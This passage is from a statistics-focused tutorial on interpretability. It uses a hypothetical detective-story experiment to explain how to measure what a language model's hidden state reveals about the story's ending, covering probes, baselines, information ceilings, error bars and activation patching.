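The researcher samples 50 new endings from each of the 2,000 test prefixes. Suppose half of the prefixes always lead to the same thief, and the other half lead to either of two suspects with equal probability. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for the first half and 1 bit for the second, or 0.5 bits on average. The ceiling is therefore 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits, and no predictor can have an expected accuracy above 75% in naming the thief.

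With ten endings per prefix, the estimated ceiling would average 1.54 bits, which is slightly too high. With 50, it averages 1.51. A ceiling from training a predictor on the whole prefix tends to be too low, because anything the predictor misses lowers it. Garg warns that this makes the probe look better than it is.

Sampling 100,000 endings of 600 tokens takes 60 million tokens. Using only 200 of the prefixes would take 6 million, but would raise the ceiling's standard error from about 0.011 to 0.035 bits. To measure the ceiling at many positions, the researcher could use Bigelow and colleagues' smoothing method, but its error bars are unreliable. In their tests, the method's 90% intervals contained the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time.

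### Probes, readers and controls

The researcher trains a linear probe on the state at token 200 and a text-only predictor on word counts from the same prefix. The researcher then subtracts each predictor's test loss from 2 bits to get the information that predictor recovers.

| Predictor | Loss (bits) | Information about the thief (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% for every suspect | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Probe trained on shuffled endings | 2.03 | −0.03 |
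| Probe of an untrained network | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| Word counts | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Probe of the state | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Word counts and state together | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| Ceiling | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The shuffled-endings probe scores slightly below zero, as expected, because it has learned chance patterns that don't hold in the test set. A score clearly above zero would suggest that the training and test sets share stories. The researcher should also check that the procedure can detect information that is present. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) does this by giving its probes a feature that encodes the outcome. Here, adding the thief's identity to the state should bring the loss close to zero.

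The probe of the untrained network also has to predict the trained model's endings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of comparison. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and used a standard analysis that found "responses" to human emotions.

An untrained network can score above zero. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which looks for signs of memorized text, an untrained network produced about three fifths of the average effect. In the detective example, the untrained network's state gives 0.2 bits, compared with 1.1 bits from the trained model's state.

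### The state's advantage

For each test story, the researcher subtracts the state probe's loss from the word-count predictor's loss. The differences average 0.3 bits, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√2,000 = 0.027 bits, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.25 to 0.35.

Comparing the two predictors story by story makes the result more precise. If each predictor's own losses also have a standard deviation of 1.2 bits, treating them as two unrelated samples would give a larger standard error, 0.038, because it ignores that some stories are hard for both predictors.

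The calculation assumes 2,000 separate stories. If the test set contained 500 stories in four paraphrases each, the standard error could be as high as 0.054. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The formula also omits variation from retraining the predictors on new stories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Even if that were true here, 0.3 bits would be more than four standard errors from zero.

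The last predictor in the table combines the word counts with the state, as Hewitt and colleagues propose. It recovers 1.15 bits, which is 0.35 bits more than the word counts recover alone. This gain is slightly larger than the 0.3-bit difference between the state probe and the word counts, because the word counts contain some information that the state probe misses.

Garg would also report the probe's share of the headroom, the gap between the text baseline and the ceiling. Garg defines this share for the fraction of variance explained, but the same formula works in bits and gives (1.1 − 0.8)/(1.5 − 0.8) = 43%.

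### Moving a state from one story to another

To test whether the state can influence the ending, the researcher divides the test stories into 1,000 random pairs. For each pair, the researcher replaces the recipient story's state at token 200 with the donor story's, at the layer the probe used, and samples a new ending for the recipient. Without this patch, the recipient's thief matches the donor's 25% of the time by chance. Suppose the patch raises the match rate to 40%, with a 95% interval of 37% to 43%.

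The highest rate to expect is 75%, because if the model continued the donor's own prefix again, it would name the same thief every time for the settled half of the prefixes and half the time for the others. The patch therefore raises the rate by 15 of a possible 50 percentage points, or 30%.

The effect looks smaller in bits. If the mismatches are spread evenly over the other three suspects, a match rate of 40% corresponds to 0.08 bits of mutual information between the two endings, and 75% corresponds to 0.79 bits. The patch therefore has only 10% of the possible effect by this measure, so a report should give the match rates themselves.

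Donor states should come from real stories in the same format. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that adding random noise to the input could point to different parts of a model than swapping in a similar word, possibly because the noise pushes the model into abnormal states. They recommend measuring the effect by the difference between two tokens' scores. That works when the outcome is the next token, but here the researcher has to sample whole endings and count them.

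Random damage to the model can't explain the 40%, because it would not favor the donor's thief. But the copied state could carry something other than a choice of thief. If the donor story had just mentioned muddy boots, the state might bring the boots into the recipient's story, and the model might then choose the gardener because of them.

### Other results, other conclusions

The table gives the strongest statement that each set of results would support.

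| Results | Strongest supported statement |
|---|---|
| Probe 1.1 bits, word counts 0.8, patch raises matches to 40% | The state reveals 0.3 bits more about the thief than word counts do, and copying it can shift the ending. |
| Same probe and patch, but a stronger text reader recovers 1.05 bits | The state predicts the thief and can shift the ending, but its advantage over this reader is at most about 0.1 bits. |
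| Probe 1.7 bits, ceiling 1.5 | None about the model; the measurement contains an error. |
| Probe 1.1 bits, word counts 0.8, matches stay at 25% | The state reveals more about the thief than word counts do, but replacing it alone at this layer has no detectable effect. |

**A stronger baseline.** Suppose the researcher trains a second language model to predict the thief from the same prefixes, and its loss is 0.95 bits. It might use the fact that only the niece knew where the necklace was, a clue that word counts can't capture. The state's advantage falls to 0.05 bits, although neither the state nor its probe has changed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats the strongest baseline. The choice of baseline also mattered in *Confidence Without Cause*, where the probe's AUROC was 0.11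 higher than that of a word-based classifier but only 0.033 higher than that of a predictor based on the model's uncertainty, and the interval for the smaller gap included zero.

If the paired differences still have a standard deviation of 1.2, the interval around the 0.05-bit advantage runs from just below zero to 0.10 bits. The researcher would need about 4,500 test stories, by Miller's formula, for an 80% chance of detecting an advantage this small. With 2,000 stories, the smallest advantage the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting is 0.075 bits.

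With less work, the researcher could reuse the 50 endings from the ceiling measurement and average each story's loss over them. If the random choice of ending causes half of the variance, this narrows the interval to between 0.01 and 0.09 bits. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining paired comparisons with averaging can reveal differences several times smaller. If the researcher had decided beforehand that any difference under 0.1 bits was negligible, the result would support the claim that the state has no meaningful advantage over this reader. The researcher should also check the predictor that combines the reader with the state, because the two may be useful on different stories.

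**A probe above the ceiling.** A probe can legitimately outperform a text reader, but it can exceed the true ceiling only by chance. The excess of 0.2 bits here is about seven standard errors, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A probe that recovers 1.7 bits has an average loss of 0.3 bits. Even if all of that loss came from the open prefixes, it would average only 0.6 bits on them, which is below the lowest possible expected loss of 1 bit. The researcher should therefore look for a leak or mismatched sampling settings.

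A patch can have no effect even when the model uses the information, because the model may have other copies. Ma and Rui found no effect in most of their models. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the main attention heads for a task in GPT-2 lowered the model's preference for the right answer only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. The next step is to patch every layer at token 200, then add more and more of the earlier positions. Replacing everything the model has stored is equivalent to continuing the donor's story, so the match rate must eventually reach 75%. If it doesn't, the patching code is faulty.

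Even a successful patch shows only that the copied state is enough to shift some endings. Whether the model needs that state is a separate question (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The researcher could try to answer it by deleting the direction the probe uses, but would then have to train a new probe on what remains to check whether the information is gone. When Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted one direction from small networks, new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. If a new probe still recovers 1.1 bits about the thief, the deletion hasn't removed the information, and the size of its effect wouldn't show whether the model needed it.

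These results don't support a claim about planning, because the experiment doesn't test whether the model shapes the middle of the story to suit the ending. To test that, the researcher could cut the last paragraph from the patched stories and have the unpatched model finish them. If the clues in the middle pointed to the donor's thief, the unpatched model would name that suspect more often than chance.

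### Why one score isn't enough

Dividing the probe's 1.1 bits by the outcome's 2 bits gives a "planning score" of 55%, but this score doesn't show whether the state adds anything to the text or affects the ending. A second model could get the same score with a ceiling of 1.15 bits, a text reader that recovers 1.1 bits, and a state patch that has no effect. The probe would then find nothing in that model's state beyond what the reader finds in the text. The first model's state has a clear advantage over word counts and can shift the ending.

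The share of headroom has a different weakness, which is that it can stay about the same when the probe recovers much less information. Suppose that at token 100 the ceiling is 0.8 bits, word counts recover 0.3 and the probe recovers 0.5. The share is 40%, close to the 43% at token 200, even though the probe recovers less than half as much information as it does there. Garg found a similar pattern in small networks trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On noisier data, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the headroom went from 78% to 82%. The raw scores fell because less information was available, though the probe recovered about the same share of it. Garg recommends reporting both the raw scores and the share, with several baselines if no single one is the obvious choice.

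For the detective stories, a complete report would fit in one table. The ± figures are 95% margins.

| Quantity | Result | Details to give with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome entropy | 2.00 bits | Four suspects; token 200; temperature 1 |
| Ceiling | 1.50 ± 0.02 bits | 50 endings from each of 2,000 prefixes |
| State probe | 1.10 ± 0.05 bits | Linear; layer chosen on separate stories |
| Shuffled endings | −0.03 bits | Shuffled across stories |
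| Untrained network | 0.20 bits | All weights random |
| Word counts | 0.80 bits | State's advantage: 0.30 ± 0.05 |
| Trained language model reading the text | 1.05 bits | State's advantage: 0.05 ± 0.04, averaged over 50 endings per story |
| Effect of patching | Matches rise from 25% to 40% ± 3 points | One layer and position; 1,000 random pairs; maximum 75% |
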